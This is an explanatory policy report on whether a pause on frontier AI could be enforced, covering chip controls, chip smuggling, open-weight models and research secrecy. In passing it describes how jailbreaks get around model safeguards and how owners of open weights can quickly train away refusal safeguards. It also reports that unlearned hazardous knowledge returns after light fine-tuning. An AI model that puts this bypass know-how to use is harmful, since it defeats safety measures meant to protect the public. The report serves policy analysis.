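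A coalition of that kind could plausibly prevent frontier training in a country that stayed out, because the necessary data centres are enormous and depend on imported chips. It would have far less control over copying, since a website in a single uncooperative country could supply existing weights to the whole world, though it could supply better models only if someone had trained them.

Other countries may also adopt their own bans without waiting for a treaty. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the campaign group ControlAI, which supports a British ban on developing superintelligence, is working with legislators elsewhere on similar laws.

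### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it restricts | Limit | Duration | Who must join | What a home user could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training, clusters of chips and some research | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training; 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades | The US and China, then everyone else | Run downloaded models, fine-tune them and train small ones |
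| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with any of six traits, and advanced AI | 10²⁵ operations for the pause; traits alone for the ban on possession | Bans permanent; pause until a new department has staff and rules | The US | Use permitted hosted models; keeping a capable downloaded model could be a crime |
| Data centre moratorium | Building and upgrading AI data centres | AI use "at scale", or over 20 megawatts with dense racks or liquid cooling | Until new laws expressly end it | The US, with export bans on countries lacking similar laws | Everything they do now |
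| Aguirre's caps | Training and running very large systems | 10²⁷ FLOP for training; 10²⁰ operations a second for running | No fixed end | The US and China, then others | Everything they do now |
| PauseAI's treaty | Training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 10²⁵ FLOP, 10¹² weights or abilities beyond GPT-4's | Until developers can show safety | All countries | Run downloaded models; further training of the better ones might be illegal |

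## Can AI chips be controlled, down to the home computer?

Governments could probably keep track of the large data centres that train frontier models, although hundreds of thousands of chips have slipped past US export controls. Groups of one or two dozen chips are much harder to find. Policing the computers in people's homes would take either mass surveillance or new kinds of hardware.

### Why proposals for a pause start with chips

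Anyone can copy data and methods for almost nothing, but chips have to be made in factories. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, and frontier training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. Buyers on that scale can be traced through their orders, buildings and electricity bills.

Chips are also a chokepoint, a scarce input with few suppliers that governments can use to control a technology. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for making these chips' main processors, most of which probably come from two or three plants. Those plants need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Two or three companies dominate the market for the chips' special high-speed memory.

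The draft treaty would use this concentration to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If governments still couldn't prevent smuggling, they could ban the production of new AI chips.

The number of suppliers is growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI. China is building its own chip industry. The US government decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, partly to keep Chinese companies using American designs, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that this has changed China's plans. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that "any single point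 of control will be circumvented". That may be true in the long run, but even ten or fifteen years of control would matter a great deal to a pause.

### Watching large data centres

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before counting the cooling. Satellites can see the power lines, substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which need similar power lines, in case one hides a data centre.

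Even when inspectors know where a data centre is, they still need to find out whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips above the limit, and would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved them. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, because ordinary training needs far more communication than running a model does. That method will become less reliable as developers learn to train with little communication, which projects that train over the internet already do.

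Nearly all of this is still only proposed. In 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, enforces export controls with resources that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as extremely constrained. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. Chips that could report their own activity or be switched off remotely are further away. Scher and colleagues expect versions that could withstand a capable state to take two to five years to develop, and more time to install.

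### Can a chip prove where it is?

The most promising technology is ping-based location verification. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. This gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Its owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer.

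In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes his team's comparison of five ways to check a chip's location. Only pinging and physical inspection met the team's standards. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pinging in any of them.

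Pinging can fail if someone who has the chip extracts its key and puts the key in a decoy machine in Singapore. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead, a method that recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A chip's location may also reveal little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for a firm with ties to China.

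The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. An industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, claims that Nvidia's representatives told him privately they could carry out the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In November 2026, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" inspections instead of pinging the chips. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

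### What smuggling shows

Smugglers have already beaten inspections. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst, told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. In December 2026 US prosecutors alleged a similar trick with replica servers, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

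Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to count nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had gone to China illegally, or gone missing, by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its central estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's.

Other, less complete evidence also indicates that the trade is substantial. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it considers the sellers' figures unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi,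 2026) identifies purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia as likely routes. Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

A leak of 3% would be serious for a pause. If 660,000 H100s ran at their rated speed in one data centre, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. But the chips are spread among many buyers, and a government that wanted to bring them together would have to build a site large enough to spot in satellite images.

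Export controls are also harder to enforce than a treaty would be in one respect, because American investigators cannot search data centres in China. If China signed a treaty, its police could look for illegal clusters and foreign inspectors could check their work. The treaty would still fail if the Chinese or American government hid its own project, so Scher and colleagues want each country to keep gathering its own intelligence.

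This black market matters little to home users, because few households would pay $30,000 for a smuggled chip when they can legally buy a gaming card for a tenth of the price.

### Why sixteen chips are hard to find

MIRI's draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, yet MIRI concedes that a cluster of that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". H100s usually come eight to a server, so 16 would take two servers, which would fit in a garage. Together the chips draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a fast home charger for an electric car.

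Scher and colleagues rated how useful different methods would be for finding clusters of various sizes within a country. The table lists the methods they rated highest and the date by which they hope to have registered the clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
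| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | Day 100 | Reporting, inspections, interviews, payments, undercover work, watching the black market |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | Reporting, payments, undercover work, watching the black market |
| 1 | 0.7 kW | 32 years | Never | None |

To locate chips already sold, investigators would start with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. They would compare the records with what owners had declared, then interview the technicians who install the servers. Governments could pay owners to hand over their chips, including broken ones that somebody might repair. Owners could also keep their chips but move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Chip companies could put location tracking into an update that also fixes security flaws,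 though owners could refuse to install it.

The most useful methods for finding someone with only 16 chips depend on the owner coming forward or doing business with someone who reports them. Somebody who bought two servers legally before the treaty and told nobody might never be found.

Fifty clusters of 16 chips, linked over the internet, could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days if linking them did not reduce their efficiency. The draft bans such networks, but inspectors would have trouble finding one whose parts they could not see. If efficiency triples each year, a single H100 could do the work of today's 16 after about two and a half years, and monitoring would have to cover single chips to provide the same protection.

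### How much computing power do homes hold?

Nobody has counted the computing power in homes, but a rough estimate is possible. Valve reported that its PC games shop, Steam, had 132 million monthly users in 2021. If 100 million homes have a gaming PC with a graphics card a twentieth as powerful as an H100, those cards together would equal 5 million H100s. The true figure could easily be half or twice that.

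Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that the world's AI chips had as much computing power as about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Gaming PCs may therefore have had nearly a quarter as much computing power as AI chips. The proportion is probably falling, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

If perfectly linked, all those gaming PCs could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under six hours. Slow home connections and the need to recruit 100 million owners make this impossible. Still, the estimate shows how much hardware a pause would have to cover if the limit ever fell to a single card.

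### When a gaming card came under export control

In October 2023 the US government extended its controls on exports to China to one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. Under the rules, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The RTX 4090 does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 5,300 (660 × 8). Chips not designed or sold for data centres were exempt only if they scored below 4,800.

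Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a version for China with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a score just under the limit. Chinese gamers could still buy nearly the same card. Press reports from late 2023 described workshops in China that took the processors out of gaming cards and mounted them on boards for AI servers.

The episode shows that a government can regulate a consumer product by its computing speed, and that the manufacturer will comply. But the rule applied only to companies exporting to certain countries. Americans and Europeans could buy as many RTX 4090s as they liked, and no official had to find out who owned one.

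### What policing homes would take

To control private ownership, a government would have to register new and second-hand sales and search the homes of people it suspected of hiding a graphics card. Monitoring electricity use or internet traffic would not help, because a gaming PC in heavy use draws about as much power as a small heater and can train a model without sending any data.

The government could instead put monitoring software on every PC. Suppose 100 of the 100 million owners are training something forbidden, and the software catches 99% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent owners. Police would then receive about 100,000 alerts, of which 99 would be genuine. To investigate, they would have to look at what tens of thousands of innocent people had been doing on their computers.

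Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable anyway. Their draft restricts research so that monitoring never becomes necessary.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) asks what humanity should do if that need arises. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one by luck, since nobody can see a ball's colour before drawing it or put it back afterwards.

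Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. A bomb turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make, but Szilard could not have known that in advance. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

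In that world Szilard might have kept quiet, but another physicist would eventually have discovered the same thing. Once the method was public, governments would have had to take away everybody's glass, metal or batteries to prevent its use. Among millions of people with the means to destroy a city, a few would have done it, out of hatred or madness, or to blackmail others. Bostrom concludes that civilisation as we know it would probably have ended.

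The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. The default condition has these features:

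- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to stop states from harming everyone's interests.
- People's motives vary so much that at least a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes three other kinds of vulnerability besides easy nukes. A technology might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, give millions of people a reason to do slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster, or carry a hidden danger that destroys its inventors by accident. Home AI would resemble easy nukes if one malicious person could use it to kill millions. The loss of control that Yudkowsky fears is closer to the hidden danger, and to prevent it the police would have to stop curious people as well as malicious ones.

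Bostrom doubts that either restricting the development of dangerous technology or changing people's motives would be enough alone. Changing motives would have to work on almost everybody. The other remedies he considers are extremely effective policing and stronger global governance, and policing matters most against easy nukes.

Bostrom illustrates what such policing could look like with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software continuously analyses the recordings, with some protections for privacy. If it detects suspicious activity, a human officer looks at the feed and can intervene. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers what else people could do with such a system. He claims that a vulnerable world would give people some reason to want this kind of policing, though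 they would have to weigh that reason against the dangers, and he does not propose building the system now.

### Who would watch the watchers?

The most serious of those dangers, which Bostrom acknowledges, is abuse of power. The people running the panopticon would have motives as varied as everybody else's. They could identify opponents before any opposition organised, and since the system would have to be worldwide, nobody could escape to a freer country. A permanent global tyranny might be as bad as many of the disasters the system was meant to prevent. Bostrom also considers building the system but leaving it switched off, and admits that just building it would create a risk that somebody turns it on.

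His argument is still hard to dismiss if a black ball exists and ordinary people can get hold of it. Faced with real easy nukes, most people would probably accept the tags. Whether superintelligence on a home computer fits that premise depends on how little computing such a system would need, which is unresolved. The less likely it is that a home computer could run one, the weaker the case for risking tyranny.

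The panopticon is also poorly suited to controlling AI. A camera can show somebody assembling a bomb, but a person training a dangerous model may look the same as a person playing a game, because both are sitting in front of a PC. To tell them apart, the authorities would have to know what the computer was doing, and then they would not need the cameras.

### Home computers that refuse dangerous programs

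Some supporters of a pause think this choice between surveillance and disaster is avoidable. In online debates, they propose using the pause to design home computers that keep their owners' data private but block dangerous programs. They would also stop improving chips and training methods before ordinary PCs became dangerous, which they think could delay the problem for a century or more. Critics answer that if training methods keep improving, then in 10 to 15 years equipment too small to look like a data centre could train models more capable than today's best.

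The basic technique is code signing, which iPhones and games consoles already use. A developer submits a program to the organisation that holds a secret signing key. The organisation checks the program and adds a digital signature, a number that can't be produced without the key. The device runs the program only if the signature is valid. This test takes place inside the device, so nobody has to see the owner's files. One version of the proposal would apply code signing to AI chips costing more than $1,000, but not to ordinary processors.

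Supporters say few people would notice the controls, since they already use locked phones and game consoles. Critics reply that people choose those devices freely and can buy an unlocked computer whenever they want one.

Deciding what the lock should refuse is harder. Training a model, running one and simulating the weather all consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so a card cannot easily detect a dangerous program by its arithmetic. A list of approved programs would work better, but students and scientists write new ones every day, so the card might let them run unsigned code slowly or for a limited number of operations. A list of forbidden weights would be easy to evade, because slightly changing a few numbers produces a different file that behaves almost the same.

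Nvidia has tried a mild form of this. In 2021 it sold gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed, to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card model, and by 2022 miners had a program that bypassed it on most of the others. If cards had a similar limit on AI, a single published workaround could unlock millions of them.

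A lock built into the chip would be stronger than one in software. But a home user has the chip on their desk and unlimited time to attack it, which is about the worst case for a security designer. New locks also would not affect the cards people already own. Those cards will wear out over a decade or so, so locks on new chips would come in time only if training methods do not become efficient enough for the old cards before then.

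Locked graphics cards are technically feasible, because very few companies design the chips, and they would stop most people from doing anything forbidden. But if a single skilled person could cause the harm, the lock would have to be part of a wider system that also held back research.

### Who would hold the keys?

A lock removes the need to watch people at home, but it gives great power to whoever signs the programs. A company could block its competitors' programs. A government could refuse to sign encrypted messaging apps, or software that journalists use to get round censorship. Unlike a police search, a refusal would affect every owner at once.

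Several organisations could share the power of approval. Scher and colleagues mention a scheme in which AI chips would need approval from multiple parties to keep working. For home computers, a program might need signatures from any three of five independent key holders. Three holders would then have to conspire to approve a dangerous program, and three would have to refuse to sign to block a harmless one. Requiring all five signatures would make dangerous approvals harder but would let a single government censor the whole world's software.

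The United States is not moving towards locks of this kind. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters of the Chip Security Act promise the same. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch, even for the most advanced data-centre chips.

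## Can AI models and research findings be withheld or withdrawn?

The owner of a hosted model can withdraw it worldwide within hours, but nobody can withdraw published weights. Governments can still influence which weights companies publish next and who can conveniently run the largest ones. Research methods are harder to contain than weights, though secrecy has delayed rivals by between four months and two years.

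### Switching off Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, so it covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Officials feared that a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, might give users access to the models' hacking skills. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, this was the first time the United States had put export controls on an AI model instead of on chips.

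Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, until the company agreed to more safeguards and the government lifted the order.

Critics regard the episode as a failure. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders. But Z.ai must already have been developing the model, and US government testers found it significantly less capable at cyber work than the best American hosted models.

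The order showed that a state can take a hosted model away from private individuals. It took one letter to one company, and no customer had a copy of the model to keep using. The order failed to cut off foreigners alone, but a pause that applied to everybody would not need to make that distinction.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

On 27 July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and downloads in about three hours over a gigabit connection. A 16 GB model for a gaming graphics card downloads in about two minutes.

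After a release like this, control slips away in stages:

1. People download complete copies. Each works as well as the original, and running one involves no contact with Moonshot, so the company has no account to close.
2. Some of them upload their copies to other sites or share them directly between computers. Deleting the original page does nothing to these.
3. Others quantize the file or train it a little further, so software that searches for the exact original will miss their versions.
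4. If somebody discovers a danger, Moonshot can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a government persuades 99.9% of them to delete it. Ten people still have it, and any one of them can supply everybody else again.

Built-in safeguards don't solve the problem, because they consist mostly of training the model to refuse certain requests, and a user with the weights can undo that training. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that this is quick and easy. A company that publishes a model should therefore assume it is also publishing a version without safeguards.

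### Where a government can still act

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are sites where people download models, companies that rent out servers, and laboratories that publish.

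The largest download site, Hugging Face, is a company, so a court could order it to remove a model. A US order would not bind ModelScope, the equivalent site run by Alibaba. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The article favours banning models that fail a safety review, and compares Peng's objection to the gun lobby's slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Peng is right that determined people would still get the weights, but many casual users would probably not look elsewhere for a model that had been removed from the usual site.

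Rules for hosting companies would have more effect on the biggest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for home machines, so nearly every private individual who uses it does so on a company's servers. If governments barred those companies from running it, the file would still circulate, but hardly any household could use it at a practical speed. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, likewise directs policymakers towards the firms that provide access to models. But such rules would not affect models that fit on one graphics card, and a customer who rents bare servers could still load a private copy unless the host inspects customers' files.

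AI models are easiest to restrict at the laboratories that train them, because few laboratories can afford to train a model capable enough to cause concern. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. But by Raschka's measure, if Chinese laboratories had published nothing, the best downloadable model in early December would have been only about three months older. Cutting off the supply would have required American companies to stop publishing models too.

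Stopping new releases would also slow the spread of existing capabilities to home computers. Kimi itself will not fit on a gaming graphics card for many years. Home computers will get its abilities sooner only if someone trains and publishes a smaller model that has them.

### What Washington and Beijing have done so far

*The Open Weight Paradox* describes a US export rule from January 2025, since rescinded, that restricted the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. Officials thought enforcement would be impractical once weights had been published. As a result, the rule was stricter on models that their owners could still switch off than on published models, which nobody could switch off.

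In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List restricts what American firms may supply to a foreign company. It doesn't make it a crime to keep that company's weights, so a listing would hurt Moonshot but wouldn't affect the copies of Kimi that people already have. Sanctions could go further and stop Americans from doing any business with Moonshot.

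Other American companies took the opposite position. In an open letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August, they argued that the country's leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem, not on any single frontier model. The executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary 30-day review of new models' cyber abilities before release.

In China, the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Nine days after that news broke, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next theme was to "ensure security and controllability", and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to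 balance openness and security, although some listeners thought the speech had settled the matter. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a compromise in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

A draft of new export controls followed on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports these terms:

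- Foreigners may go on using Chinese models through websites, apps and other hosted services.
- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or academic papers, falls outside the controls.
- New open-source releases need a licence, with a simplified procedure.
- Exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once, before the rules were final.

China's draft export controls would also forbid exporting large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, and an account affiliated with state television described the licences for such releases as automatic.

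An automatic licence blocks nothing, but it gives officials a procedure they could later use to refuse licences. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the draft as a signal that Beijing could shut off the outflow, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes it as a potential shift away from long-standing support for open models. In July, Uren predicted that the golden age of capable open-weight models was ending. It had not ended by early December, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

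China's reasons for openness may not last. Cheung and Wang describe openness as a response to a shortage of computing power, and say free weights help offset the shortage, partly by giving domestic chipmakers a model to optimise for. Z.ai's product director has said companies need to be open "right now" for people to use their models. A company with a secure market, or a government frightened by what a new model can do, would see less benefit in giving the weights away.

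### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer that intends to publish a model can try to keep it from learning dangerous material. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

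The effect is small, probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug already has most of the skills needed to exploit one. The approach is more promising in biology, because an attacker needs particular facts that have little use elsewhere.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the excluded text. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it, more than ten times as well as models given the usual safeguards after training.

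That much retraining takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a day and a half on a gaming card. A lack of computing power would therefore not stop a home user from going further, but the difficulty of finding the text might. 300 million tokens is as long as about 2,500 books, and the user would have to know which books to look for. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it along with the question, for example through a search tool.

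Trying to erase knowledge after training works much less well. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues took a model whose developers had suppressed its hazardous knowledge and trained it on ten unrelated examples, after which most of the dangerous ability returned. The knowledge was still in the weights, and the developers had only made it harder to reach.

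Removing data before training is therefore worth doing for biology, although it cannot help with models already in circulation. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority rather than leave their development to China. Such models could become the standard choice for businesses and students, but someone planning an attack would still choose the least restricted model available.

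*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, in which a developer widens access in stages instead of choosing between secrecy and full publication. That gives testers time to find dangerous abilities while the developer can still withdraw the model.

### How long do methods stay secret?

A training method can be much smaller than a file of weights. Sometimes a researcher can explain the main idea in a sentence, and no one can confiscate it from the people who heard it. Laboratories have become secretive about their methods, mainly for commercial reasons, and rivals have caught up anyway:

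| What OpenAI kept back | Announced | Comparable model from outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full-size weights | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3's weights | May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 2 years |
| GPT-4's size, data and training method | March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months |
| How o1 learned to reason at length | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

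Two master's students built OpenGPT-2 with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The last delay was the shortest, perhaps because teaching an existing model to reason took far less computing than training one from scratch. DeepSeek later said that stage cost $294,000. It also published its method, so others didn't have to rediscover it.

In all these cases, people were free to try to reproduce the work, and most had generous funding. They also knew the goal was reachable, because OpenAI had announced its results. Under a pause, a company could not legally spend millions on reproducing a forbidden model, so secrets would probably last longer than those in the table.

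MIRI's draft treaty would go beyond secrecy and restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues define restricted research to include better methods for creating frontier models, training spread over many sites, training designed for consumer hardware, more efficient AI chips, and any approach to AI outside today's machine learning. The last category is aimed at Byrnes's worry that a new method might need very little computing.

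Such a ban would bind companies, universities, journals and conferences. Regulators could not reliably find a person testing an idea at home on one gaming graphics card. They would notice that person only when the result was published, and perhaps not even then if it was published anonymously. But most progress comes from people who work together and build on one another's papers, and a ban would break up that collaboration.

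Even a partial effect would be valuable to supporters of a pause. If a research ban cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 1.7-fold, the cost of a training run would take between 13 and 14 years to fall from $100 million to $1,000, instead of about 8.

Withholding findings would do considerable harm. Much of the research that makes AI cheaper also makes it more useful in medicine or reduces its electricity use, and officials would have to decide which papers to restrict. Safety research would suffer too, because findings about how a model works inside may also help people train a better one. People who expect superintelligence to be deadly will accept these losses, but skeptics will think the government is censoring science for no good reason.

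### Stolen weights

Theft can quickly turn a hosted model into a published one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an early Mistral model. Neither leak required hacking, because the people responsible already had access.

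*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) lists 38 distinct ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It sets out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Because the files are so large, one useful defence is to limit how much data can leave the data centre. If only 10 GB a day can leave without a special check, a thief needs 100 days to extract a 1,000 GB model without triggering one.

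A long pause would make security more important, because the most capable existing models would keep their value while nobody could legally train better ones. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies hold such models and each has a 5% chance of a leak every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With a 1% annual chance for each company, it is 39%. A pause that might last decades therefore needs much better security than a company needs to stay a few months ahead of its competitors.

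A stolen model does not always reach the public. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, while a criminal might sell them and an activist might post them online. Leaks would spread only models that already exist.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish. A law requiring a licence to publish model weights would be one of these if weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they do.

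The case for protecting model weights as speech is that researchers learn from weights and communicate by sharing them, and that US courts have treated encryption code as speech in some circumstances. One counterargument is that programmers write code that other programmers can read, while an algorithm sets the weights, and no one can read a trillion numbers as an argument. A government could also say it objects to what the file does when someone runs it, regardless of any ideas it expresses.

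Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove its case there. Under similar rules for model weights, an agency might have 30 days to object to a release and would then have to persuade a judge. That seems workable for a few dozen large models a year, but licensing every hobbyist who wants to share a fine-tuned version would be much harder to justify.

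### Do open models protect people from authoritarian control?

Whoever controls a hosted model can watch what people ask, refuse to answer, or cut them off, and a government can order the owner to do any of these. Millions of people lost access to Fable 5 because of one letter. A model on a private disk keeps working whatever the government thinks of its owner, so many people see open weights as a safeguard against tyranny. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, even the American defence contractor Palantir has advised customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate".

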